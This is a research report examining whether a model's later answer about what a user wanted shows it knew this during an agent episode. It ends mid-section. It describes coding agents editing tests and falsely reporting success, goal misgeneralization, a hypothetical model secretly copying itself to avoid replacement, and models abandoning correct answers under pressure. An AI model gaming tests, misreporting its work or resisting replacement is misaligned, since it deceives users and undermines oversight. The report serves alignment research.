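# Asking a language model what the user wanted: in the same conversation or in a separate query

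## Why it matters whether the model knew what the user wanted

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, change them and run programs. Suppose a user gives one a program that fails an automatic test and asks it to fix the bug. The agent changes the value that the test expects, reruns everything and reports that all tests pass, but the bug is still there. When someone later asks the agent what the user wanted, it correctly answers that the user wanted the bug fixed.

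The agent's answer may show that it knew what the user wanted when it edited the test, or only that it knew when asked. The answer came later, in reply to a different text, and a language model's output depends heavily on the text it has just received. This uncertainty affects whether the failure should be described as pursuing the wrong goal or as having lost track of something the agent needed.

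The example is invented but ordinary. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides an environment in which agents can easily edit the test files, and one of its measures detects such edits. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes this behaviour as "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests, expected outputs and anything else that decides whether code counts as correct. All of this is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the task setup instead of doing the task as intended.

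### Where one can put the question

A language model takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts "conditional next-token predictors" as an accurate description of this mechanism, but a misleading one if taken as a full account of the systems people build on it. "Conditional" means that the prediction depends on the context, which is all the text the model receives, including the standing instructions, the user's request, the files it has opened, the error messages and its own earlier output. The numbers the model learned in training normally stay fixed while people use it. So if the same model edits a test at one point and explains at another that nobody wanted the test edited, the difference comes from the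 two contexts or from chance in picking the tokens.

The episode is the original conversation or task run in which the agent edited the test. There are three places to ask about it.

In a fresh query, one pastes the user's request into a new conversation and asks what the user wants. The context contains only the request and the question, without the files, error messages and failed attempts that had accumulated by the time of the edit. In a follow-up question, one asks at the end of the episode, after the edit, with all the earlier turns still in context, including the model's edit and its report of success. In a mid-episode question, one copies the episode up to just before the edit and asks there. This comes closest to the context in which the agent acted, but the context still differs because the question adds text that is directly about the user's wishes.

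### Latent, accessible and used knowledge

"The agent knew what the user wanted" can mean several things. It can mean that some prompt can bring the knowledge out of the model (latent knowledge), that the model could have produced it if asked at that point in the episode (accessible knowledge), or that the knowledge influenced the model's action (used knowledge).

A correct answer given later directly supports only the claim that the knowledge is latent. This is clear for a fresh query, but it also holds for a follow-up question, because the model then answers with the edit and a pointed question about the user in its context, and the agent had neither when it acted. Showing that the knowledge was accessible before the edit takes a further argument, and showing that the agent used it takes another.

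Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) noted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that language models hold a great deal of factual knowledge but do not reliably apply it in every context. Sometimes the episode itself shows that the model had the relevant knowledge available. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent working on the web framework Django that restated an instruction about leaving the tests alone, then created a new file inside the test directory. The instruction was loosely worded (it spoke of not *having* to modify the tests), so the seriousness of the breach is debatable. But the agent could clearly retrieve the instruction, because it had just written it out. The running example has no such line, only the edit and the later answer.

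Knowledge that a model uses may not be accessible. In *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, Barnes (2021), one of the researchers behind the definition discussed below, thought it plausible that a model could use knowledge in its plans even if no prompting or training would get it to report that knowledge. Barnes compared this to subconscious human knowledge, which helps people get things done but which they cannot put into words. So a wrong answer to a mid-episode question would not quite prove that the knowledge played no part in the action.

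The word "latent" has two meanings in this literature. This report uses it for what prompting can bring out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates latent capabilities, which are available through prompting or through steering a model's internal state, from absent ones, which need training. In research on "eliciting latent knowledge", a fact is latent when it is hidden from the person who asks, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. The user's wish in the running example is not latent in this second sense, because the questioner already has the right answer and wants to find out when the model had it.

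### Capable of doing what the user wanted

It matters which of these claims is true mainly because the standard way to classify such failures is by what the model was capable of, and knowing what the user wants is one of the relevant capabilities.

The definition goes back to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from the site GitHub. Earlier writers had called a model aligned with its user if it intends to do what the user wants. Chen and colleagues found it unclear to what extent a model of this type has intentions, or what they would be, and looked for something that an experiment could measure. Informally, they called a system misaligned if it can do what people want from it and "chooses" not to, and merely incompetent if it cannot. Their more exact version runs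 as follows. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and if it is both

- capable of outputting A, and
- capable of telling apart the situations in which the user wants A and those in which the user wants B.

In the running example, A is repairing the bug and B is editing the test. The condition about telling situations apart matters because some users do want the test changed, since the program may be right and the expected value out of date. An agent that could not distinguish such a user from one with a real bug would be making a mistake about the task, which the definition would not count as misalignment. Chen and colleagues offered the conditions only as sufficient. They added in a footnote that the definition has various problems, including the question, raised by commenters on Barnes's post, of how broadly to describe A and B.

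Chen and colleagues counted a model as capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and they listed ways to show this. One is to get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on far less data than the original training used, or by altering its internals, so long as the technique draws out an ability that was already there. Another is to find a different task that the model performs and could not perform without that ability.

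None of these methods has to use the original episode. If rewording the prompt is enough to show that a model can distinguish users who want the bug fixed from users who want the expected value changed, then so is a correct answer in a new conversation. On this reading, the agent's correct answer shows that it can tell them apart, and editing the test counts as misalignment if the agent can also fix the bug.

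These routes have weaknesses. Barnes acknowledged having no precise criterion for when fine-tuning is slight enough to reveal what a model already knew instead of teaching it something new. A commenter on the same post objected to inferring what a model knows from its performance on a second task, because an outside observer can rarely be sure that a model has to do one task in order to do another. Barnes agreed that the inference requires assumptions about what happens inside the model.

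### The buggy-prompt experiment

Chen and colleagues applied their definition to Codex using HumanEval, their collection of hand-written programming problems, each with a short description of a function and tests to check it. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single wrong character. Code with a bug like this often runs without an error but returns a wrong answer. They then had Codex models of several sizes solve 158 problems. In one condition, the prompt began with three correct worked examples; in another, it began with three examples that each contained a subtle bug; and in a third, it had no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

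Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. A comment asking for correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues had expected something like this, because Codex was trained to continue text as such text usually continues, and buggy code on GitHub tends to have more buggy code after it.

They concluded that they had found misalignment, but they had stronger evidence for one condition than for the other. They showed that the model could write better code by comparing its answers to the same problems, which improved when it was given cleaner examples. To show that the model could tell what the user wanted, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would be enough to make it detect the instruction to write correct code, but they did not run that fine-tuning. The experiment that introduced the definition therefore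 did not test the condition about the user's wishes, which is the one at issue when someone asks a model what the user wanted.

Chen and colleagues also considered another explanation for their result. If the buggy prompts were unusual enough compared with the training data, the model might have done badly because it couldn't write good code after such prompts, which would show a lack of robustness. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

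That is a reasonable defence of their experiment, but the caveat is hard to reconcile with the definition. If success under any prompt proves capability, the clean examples have already proved it, and an odd prompt can't change that. The caveat makes sense only if capability depends on the context, so that the same model can be capable of good code after one prompt but not after another.

### Capable in a setting

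In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added the setting to the Codex paper's definition of capability. They say a model is capable of a task X *in setting Y* if it can quickly be tuned, by prompting or by fine-tuning on a little data, to do X well in setting Y. They called this definition provisional and hoped someone would improve on it.

Shah and colleagues distinguished two ways a trained system can fail in a new situation. In capability misgeneralization, the system can no longer do what its designers intended. In goal misgeneralization, it is still capable of doing what they intended, but behaves as if it were pursuing something else. It is enough for the system's behaviour in the new situation to amount to doing some other task well. Shah and colleagues did not require the system to have a desire or to represent a goal internally.

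One of their cases shows both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often walked the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing useful, which is capability misgeneralization. When they left the view alone and supplied a partner that walked a wrong route, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. The agent could still navigate and see its penalties, but it had learned to follow the partner instead of finding the right order.

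*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. In the best-known one, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran competently to the far right and mostly ignored the coin.

Shah and colleagues describe a short example with a language model. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer always asked for both values before giving the result. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the value of the expression once it has the values of all variables. Gopher generalized correctly to expressions with one or three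 unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and, when told that 6 was 6, answered 8.

Shah and colleagues described the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering. Gopher's answer of 8 shows that it could still do the arithmetic, so no separate conversation is needed to establish that. The dialogue doesn't show whether Gopher could have reported what the user wanted, because the experimenters did not stop it before "What's 6?" to ask whether this user wanted a question or a number. A correct answer would not be surprising, since the prompt stated the rule, but the prompt also contained ten examples that all suggested asking a question first.

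In one of their hypothetical cases, an assistant learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she prefers video calls but still books restaurants and tries to persuade her to go. This is clearly a failure of goals because the case specifies what the assistant knows at the time, which the transcript of a real episode seldom does.

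### Which reading the classification needs

Whether a failure comes from a lack of capability or from the wrong goal affects how to fix it. Ngo and colleagues illustrated this with a system that plans using two learned parts, a model that predicts what each action will lead to and another that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions should reduce capability failures, but if the scores are skewed, they can make matters worse because the system plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Similarly, a coding agent that edits tests because it lost track of the request may need only a reminder or a shorter context. If it edits them because its behaviour aims at passing tests, greater skill may just make the edits harder to spot. Langosco and colleagues also consider goal failures potentially more dangerous because a capable agent can use its capabilities to reach very bad outcomes,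 while the risk from incompetence is limited to accidents.

Suppose "capable" means capable under at least one prompt. Almost any current model can read a plain request to fix a bug and say what the user wants, so the condition about the user's wishes would nearly always be met. If a model could do something in a simple conversation but failed to do it in a cluttered one, that would count as a failure of its goals. Almost nothing would be left in the category of capability misgeneralization. Even the sphere-visiting agent with the inverted view would count as capable, because it navigates well when its view is the right way up.

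The opposite extreme, fixing every word of the context and allowing no tuning, is no better, because it leaves the model capable of little beyond what it actually did. Goal misgeneralization could then never occur, since it requires an ability that the model had but did not use.

The classification needs something in between, which keeps the context of the episode in place and allows only light tuning. Shah and colleagues proposed roughly this, and it is clear enough for an agent in a simulated landscape, where the landscape is the setting and only the agent is tuned. The setting and the tuning are harder to separate with a language model, because Shah and colleagues counted prompting as a form of tuning, but the prompt is also part of the setting. Suppose an experimenter inserts "remember that the user wants the bug fixed" just before the edit, and the agent then repairs the bug. It is unclear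 whether the sentence revealed an ability that was present in the episode or created a different episode in which the ability is present. Light fine-tuning leaves the text of the episode unchanged, but it again raises Barnes's question of how light the tuning has to be. The difference between revealing an ability and creating one seems to be a matter of degree, with no clean line.

A model's performance on a task by itself can differ measurably from its performance on the same task inside a larger one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of blocks and an instrument that returned noisy measurements of their heights. When estimating a block's height was the whole task, most models did it reasonably well. When the task was to build the tallest possible tower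 of two blocks, for which the heights are essential, they did it much worse, often because they took too few measurements. Everitt and colleagues turned the shortfall into a score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result the model's abilities would allow − random result)

If random choice would give a tower of 15 centimetres and full use of the model's measuring ability would give one of 17, a model that builds a tower of 16 scores one half. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

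The score takes the model's ability from the separate test and attributes the shortfall in the larger task to a failure to apply that ability. This is the same inference as the one from a fresh query, except that the ability is measuring rather than knowing what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues recognized part of the problem and report that their measure is distinct from the general decline of models over long contexts. But a larger task can interfere with an ability for reasons other than its length. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal, which is why they also examined their agent's internal activity.

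The agent that edited the test had the failing test, the error message and several earlier attempts in its context. The relevant question is whether, in that situation, it could still have told that the user wanted a repair and not merely a passing test. In a fresh query, the model answers without that context.

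## What a separate query changes

A fresh query usually contains the same request as the episode, but five other things differ.

- The earlier turns are gone, including the agent's own failed attempts.
- The question names the issue. When the agent edited the test, nobody was asking it what the user wanted.
- Competing instructions and pressures are absent. These might include a red test result, a standing instruction to continue until all tests pass, or a user who keeps insisting on something.
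- The model only has to answer. In the episode it had to choose a command, and choosing well meant finding the bug as well as knowing that the user wanted it found.
- Someone else has chosen how to describe the situation. Whoever writes the query decides what is relevant and leaves out the rest.

Most of these differences make the task easier. Losing the earlier turns can also make it harder, because the model may need something in them. If the user wrote halfway through the conversation that the expected value was out of date, a query containing only the first request will probably get the wrong answer about what the user wanted by the end.

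A separate query may contain only the user's request, or it may also describe what the agent did. Given only the request, the model has to infer what the user wanted. It may answer that the user wants the bug fixed, which leaves open whether it would count an edited test as a fix. A query can test this by stating that an agent changed the expected value in the test and asking whether the user would have wanted that. This tests a finer distinction but gives the model more help, because someone has already picked out the action as worth asking about. The wording matters too, since "changed the expected value so that the test passes" and "updated the expected value" invite different answers. A query that describes the action can also present it as someone else's, which avoids models' tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

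### Questionnaires and agents

Researchers often assess a language model's safety by describing a hypothetical situation in a few sentences and asking the model what it would do or which action is right. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to such questionnaires are poor evidence about an agent built on the same model. An agent receives different inputs, has far more possible outputs, interacts with its environment over many steps, and works through prompts and memory that the surrounding software supplies.

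The paper illustrates the difference in inputs with an invented case. The questionnaire version tells the model that it works inside an AI company, that an email says it will be replaced tomorrow by a version with more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then asks whether the model will do so. The agent version is a stream of workplace text that includes colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about an upgrade to a new model, and a folder with deployment instructions. The agent would have to infer that the upgrade concerns it and that copying itself is an option, because only the questionnaire states these things.

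Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence includes the well-known sensitivity of models to changes in a prompt that do not affect its meaning, and studies in which agents carried out harmful requests that the same models refused in a chat. They call the evidence preliminary, and say that how far answers carry over to agents is an open empirical question.

They object to using such answers to infer how a model tends to behave, but not to other uses, such as testing whether a model can predict people's ethical judgments. A separate query about what the user wanted can be used in both ways. The objection doesn't apply when the query tests for latent knowledge, because the test only needs to show that some prompt brings the answer out. It does apply when someone uses the same answer to infer what the agent could have said mid-episode.

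Making an instruction more prominent can make a model more likely to follow it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined formatting instructions with other work and found that models often dropped the instructions, especially those that applied only at the end of a response. A prompt format that made the instruction stand out improved compliance most when the material was long, by 13 to 21%. Asking a model what the user wanted makes the user's wishes at least as prominent.

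### Answering and acting

Models behave differently when answering a question about a task than when doing the task, even when there is no earlier conversation to remove. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models the same tasks in two ways. In one version, the model had to name the tools it would need without carrying out the task. In the other, it worked on the task normally and could call tools whenever it chose. For 398 of the tasks, such as translating or summarizing a text, the model needed no tools.

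When asked which tools these tasks needed, GPT-5 correctly named none for 94% of them, but when it did the tasks, it used no tools in only 59%. Its answers alone would overstate how well it applied the distinction. GPT-4o did better when acting than when asked, with 46% against 24%, and several other models also did better when acting. A separate answer can therefore also understate how well a model does in practice, perhaps because asking which tools are needed suggests that some are.

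In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model moving through a simulated grid and sometimes asked it directly about its surroundings. Because its answers came from separate runs of the model, the researchers analysed them separately and left them out of their measure of whether an action fitted the model's beliefs.

### Pressing a model into a false answer

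In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) directly measured how much a conversation's history changes what a model can retrieve. Their procedure, Knowledge Answer Divergence, uses factual questions.

1. Ask the model a question in two different wordings, and keep the question only if the model gets both right.
2. Have a scripted user press for one particular false answer over as many as four turns, with a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to a trusted reference.
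3. Stop at the first turn in which the model gives the false answer as its own, and save the conversation.
4. Put further questions to separate copies of the saved conversation, so that no answer can influence another, and ask again in a new conversation.

The main run used 1,500 questions and eight small models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, answered 313 questions correctly in both wordings, then abandoned the correct answer under pressure on 300 of them. When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, it answered 24 of those 300 correctly, compared with 267 when they asked in a new conversation.

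One question was where Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated. The model first answered Sarajevo, correctly, and the scripted user pushed it into saying Belgrade. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it, so the strict scoring did not count the answer as correct. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

The model gave the right answer nearly nine times in ten in new conversations, but less than one time in ten in the conversations where it had gone wrong. Someone who saw only the new conversations would miss this failure. The success rate in new conversations is high partly because the study kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly twice before any pressure. Success there mostly confirms that the model could answer these questions without pressure, and gives little information about how the pressure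 affected it.

### The same question after different histories

The gap between 24 and 267 correct answers does not measure the effect of conversation history alone, because the final questions were worded differently. In the retained conversation, the researchers told the model to set aside the user's claims and answer the original question again, but they did not repeat the question. In the new conversation, they repeated the question and told the model to answer independently from its own knowledge. The software also used different random seeds. Some of the 243 extra correct answers could come from the better prompt in the new conversation.

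Dutta and colleagues removed this problem in a controlled follow-up with the same model. They took 46 saved conversations from a separate set of questions and ended every version with the same message. It repeated the question and told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims. They also matched the seeds, so only the history before the final message varied.

| History before the final message | Correct answers out of 46 |
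|---|---|
| Full conversation, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 |
| The original question and the model's first, correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| None | 41 |

The final message was identical, so its wording cannot explain the difference between 16 and 42. This was the only difference for this model that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The unexpectedly lower score after the model's own correct answer may be due to chance. With the full history, the model repeated the false answer in 17 cases, and in the other 13 it gave neither the right answer nor the false one.

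An earlier run also kept the final wording fixed and removed parts of the same 46 conversations. With nothing removed, the model was correct in 7 cases. This was lower than the 16 in the later run, and the researchers could not fully reconstruct the technical conditions that caused the difference. When they replaced only the user's last push with neutral text and left the model's false answer in place, the model was correct in 9 cases. It was correct in 20 when they deleted the whole last exchange, including the false answer, in 23 when they removed all the pressure, and in 42 when the history was empty. The model's false answer seems to account for a good part of the effect.

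Neither the retained conversation nor the new one reproduces the moment when the model first gave the false answer, which matters for the comparison with an agent. In the retained conversation, the question is a follow-up, and the false answer is already in the context.

Dutta and colleagues did take one measurement at the turn where the model gave in to the user's pressure. In 41 other conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, they computed a score that is positive when the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the false alternatives. The score averaged 3.7 before the pressure, −4.2 when the model gave in, 1.1 when they asked again in the same conversation, and 3.5 when they asked in a new one. The score in the new conversation was so close to the original that nobody could have inferred the earlier drop from it. Even the −4.2 does not prove that the fact was inaccessible, because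 the user was demanding the false answer at that turn and the score may partly reflect compliance.

### Models that did not benefit from a new conversation

Llama 3.2 3B is the most striking case in the study, and other models behaved differently. The table gives Dutta and colleagues' results for every model in the main run and for six larger models, which they accessed through commercial services and tested on a separate set of 300 questions. As in the comparison of 24 with 267, the wording of the final question differs between the two columns.

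| Model | Conversations with a false answer | Correct when asked again there | Correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93 | 10 | 73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 300 | 24 | 267 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 87 | 47 | 83 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 199 | 185 | 194 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 159 | 143 | 151 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 20 | 9 | 17 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62 | 62 | 54 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 90 | 75 | 82 |
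| Six hosted models together | 87 | 79 | 75 |

R1-Distill-Qwen 7B returned to the right answer every time in the retained conversation but failed eight times in the new one. In three of those failures, it gave the right answer in a full sentence, but the grader accepted only a short value. In four others it gave a different answer, and in one it named a country when the question asked about something more specific.

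The researchers then repeated the eight failed questions, three times each. With the original prompt, which was just the question, the model answered correctly all 24 times. With the new conversation's prompt, which added a sentence telling the model to answer independently, the grader accepted none of the answers. Neither prompt had any history before it, so the added sentence was enough to cause the failures. The researchers chose these questions because the model had failed them, so the result can't tell us how common this effect is. But it shows that the wording of a separate query can itself change the answer, so such a query isn't a neutral measure of what a model knows.

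The six hosted models were from the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen families and had 20 to 120 billion parameters. They gave in to the pressure much less often, on 4 to 22% of the questions they had first answered correctly. When they did give in, they returned to the right answer in 79 of 87 cases in the retained conversation and 75 of 87 in a new one, so a new conversation brought them no general benefit. In the controlled comparison with identical final questions, Qwen 3.5 4B and R1-0528-Qwen3 8B also did only slightly worse with the full history than with a neutral one, and the differences were not significant after the statistical correction. Even for Llama 3.2 3B, the gap shrank when the scripted user disagreed politely, to 32 of 47 in the retained conversation against 39 of 47 in a new one.

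Conversation history can prevent a model from using information it can otherwise produce, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. A separate query alone doesn't show whether this has happened, which makes it harder to rely on.

### Telling a model to ignore the history

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether telling a model to disregard what came before gives the benefits of a fresh query within the same conversation. The tests covered 14 combinations, pairing seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with two sets of multiple-choice questions. A user repeatedly argued for a wrong option, and then one of several repairs followed. Shnaidman counted a combination as restored only if accuracy and the spread of probabilities over the options both returned close to their values in a clean conversation.

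Asking the model to ignore the pressure, having the user retract the claim, or telling the model to check its own answer restored only 2 or 3 of the 14. Removing the history restored all 14, but that result is nearly guaranteed because what remains is almost the clean conversation. Replacing the earlier conversation with a neutral summary restored 11, which is more informative. A separate query that describes an episode is also a summary, and even a fair and tidy one may leave out what misled the model.

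These were small models, but larger ones are also sensitive to what their context contains. In *PHRBench* (2026), 18 models answered science and programming questions with either an accurate or a partly false passage added to the prompt. The false passages lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost 16.9 points, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%. Within several model families, the larger models lost more points, though they also started from higher accuracy, and they explicitly corrected the false passage more often. The experimenters planted the errors, so the result does not show what happens after a model makes its own mistakes.

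A separate query can also leave out true information from the conversation. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule for catching false answers. When a model changed its answer, it had to answer the question twice more in new conversations, and the system kept the result only if those two answers agreed. The rule removed the 2 false answers out of 200 that had persisted. But in a separate set of 200 cases where the user had rightly corrected the model, it reduced the number of correct answers from 163 to zero, because the new conversations didn't include the correction. A separate query about what the user wanted has the same weakness whenever the user clarified the request during the conversation.

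### From facts to wishes

These experiments tested factual knowledge, mostly in small models, and none asked a model what a user wanted. Dutta and colleagues limit their conclusions to English factual questions and to how answers vary with the conversation, and they make no claims about how a model stores knowledge. Applying these results to a user's wishes is an extrapolation, and two differences between the two kinds of question have opposite implications for it.

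A model has to recall a fact such as the place of an assassination from training, because the question does not contain it. What a user wants in a coding task mostly comes from the request, and a separate query puts that request right next to the question. Reading off the answer is easier than recalling a fact, so a correct answer is even less surprising. But the request was also somewhere in the agent's context during the episode, and nobody was repeatedly telling the agent that the user wanted something else. An ordinary episode might therefore interfere less with knowledge of the request than the scripted pressure interfered with knowledge of facts. The experiments show that a model can answer correctly in a separate query and still fail in the conversation, but they did not measure how often this happens with user intent.

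### Mistakes that a model recognizes separately

An earlier paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), reported that models can recognize their own errors in a new session. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a series of flights connected two cities, and whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The models nearly always began with yes or no and then justified the answer. If the first word was wrong, the justification had to contain something false. For instance, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9791 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 751.

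The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim by itself in a new session, for instance whether 9791 is divisible by 13. Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues called the effect hallucination snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to make further mistakes it would otherwise avoid.

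The original question was also asked in a new session, with no earlier turns and no pressure, and GPT-4 still got it wrong. Asking it again in the same way would most likely have produced the same mistake, so GPT-4's later recognition of the error doesn't show that it knew the right answer from the start. The later question differed in that it isolated one narrow claim, and its context no longer contained the model's "No". Checking whether 13 divides a number is much easier than deciding whether the number is prime. In the prime-number task, the right answer to every such check was no, so a model that simply tended to answer no would also have scored well. ChatGPT recognized only 125 of its 339 false factorizations, which suggests that it had no strong tendency of this kind. GPT-4 recognized 346 of its 374, which is harder to interpret because such a tendency could explain part of the result.

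A separate query that describes the agent's action resembles these checks because it singles out the one doubtful step. A model may well see that changing the expected value was wrong once someone points to the change, while the agent had to notice the problem without help in the middle of its other work.

The models in that study are now old. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked at a related effect in newer open models with up to 32 billion parameters, measuring how often they made unsupported claims at the start and end of long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the rate of unsupported claims rose by about 14%, from 63% at the start to very roughly 72% at the end. In the largest, it rose by about 153%, from 11% to very roughly 28%, so the larger model was still much more accurate at the end. Unsupported claims were also more likely after another unsupported claim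 than after a supported one, and among models with up to 8 billion parameters, this ratio rose with size from 1.08 to 1.71.

Chakrabarti did not repeat the test in which models check their claims in a new session, so the work does not update the figures of 67% and 87%. But it suggests that as models learn more, a growing share of their remaining errors comes from what they have already written. If the same holds for agents, a separate query becomes less representative of a long episode as models improve, because it leaves out what the model has already written.

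### How much a correct fresh answer is worth

A calculation shows how these differences affect the strength of the evidence. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for user intent.

Suppose that before asking anything, one considers it equally likely that the agent could and could not have stated the user's wish just before the edit. In the terms used earlier, the knowledge has a 50% chance of having been accessible. If it was accessible, the model will answer a fresh query correctly with a probability of 0.95. If it was not, because the files and failed attempts had crowded it out, the model will still answer correctly with a probability of 0.85, because the fresh query removes the clutter and supplies the request again. Suppose the answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the knowledge was accessible is now

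(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.53

The correct answer raises the estimate from 50% to about 53%. The increase depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.12. This ratio is close to 1 because the model would probably have answered correctly either way.

The counts for Llama 3.2 3B give a ratio of the same order, if a fact counts as accessible in the retained conversation when the model got it right there. The model got 24 facts right in the retained conversation and 267 right in a new one. If all 24 were among the 267, it also got 243 of the other 276 right in a new conversation, or 88%. The ratio is then 1 to 0.88, or about 1.14, and a smaller overlap would make it lower.

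A wrong fresh answer would be more informative. Under the same assumptions, it has a probability of 0.05 if the knowledge was accessible and 0.15 if it was not, so it would lower the estimate from 50% to 25%. Repeating the query does not help much, because the answers are not independent. A model that reads the request correctly once in an empty conversation will usually read it correctly again, whatever happened in the episode.

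The estimate does not measure whether the agent used what it knew. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found that models can restate a brief almost perfectly and still break its constraints.

A correct answer moves the estimate far only if the model would usually have answered wrongly when the knowledge was inaccessible. If the chance of a correct answer in that case were 0.30 instead of 0.85, the same correct answer would raise the estimate from 50% to 76%. Getting closer to such a question requires keeping the context that might have blocked the knowledge, and a fresh query removes that context.

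## When a model acts without using the request

An agent may be able to say what the user wants and still base its next step on something else in its context. In the running example, the agent has just run the test, and the error message shows the value the program returned next to the value the test expected. The test file is open, and the last several steps were edits followed by reruns. The obvious next step is another edit that makes the two values match, and the agent can choose it without consulting the request at the top of the conversation.

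*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests how training could lead a model to act without using the request. Agents often learn from recorded runs, by predicting each recorded action from the text before it. Suppose a recorded agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, and its next action is to put the book there. A model can predict this by checking that the user wanted the book on the shelf, or by learning that agents that carry a book to a shelf usually put it down there. Both methods give the right prediction, so the training does little to favour the first. Their predictions would differ only if the user had wanted the book somewhere else, such as on the desk.

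### Replacing the request with "xxxx"

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents need a readable request to act. They took decision points from real runs in three simulated environments: 150 from ALFWorld (household chores), 150 from ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and 100 from WebShop (online shopping). At each point they replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions and their results, the current observation and the available actions. The prompt told the model to write some analysis and then either act or ask the user a question. Five models each responded ten times at every decision point.

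OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In nearly all the other responses, it asked for the task.

Whether the model acted depended heavily on the context. Liu and colleagues separated decision points where the context suggested a concrete next step from those where a choice was still open. If an agent is holding a phone and has just reached a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. An agent that has only just picked up the phone still has to choose where to take it. In WebShop, the context suggested a next step when every visible option, such as colour and size, had already been selected, because only the purchase remained.

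| Environment | GPT-5.6 Sol acted, all decision points | Next step suggested | Choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

The last two columns leave out 54 decision points that fit neither group. The groups also contain different situations, so the cue may not explain the whole gap between them. In WebShop, the only environment where the researchers set the grouping before running the models, the gap was small because the model nearly always acted.

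Some models wrote that the request was missing and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop, and for 920 of them it wrote in its analysis that it lacked the user's requirements. GPT-5.4 labelled all 920 actions as dependent on those missing details. Qwen3.5-Plus was on a page selling curtains, where the previous action had selected grey. It wrote that the goal was not stated, assumed that grey was a requirement ("otherwise why click it?") and bought the curtains.

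### What the masked request can and cannot show

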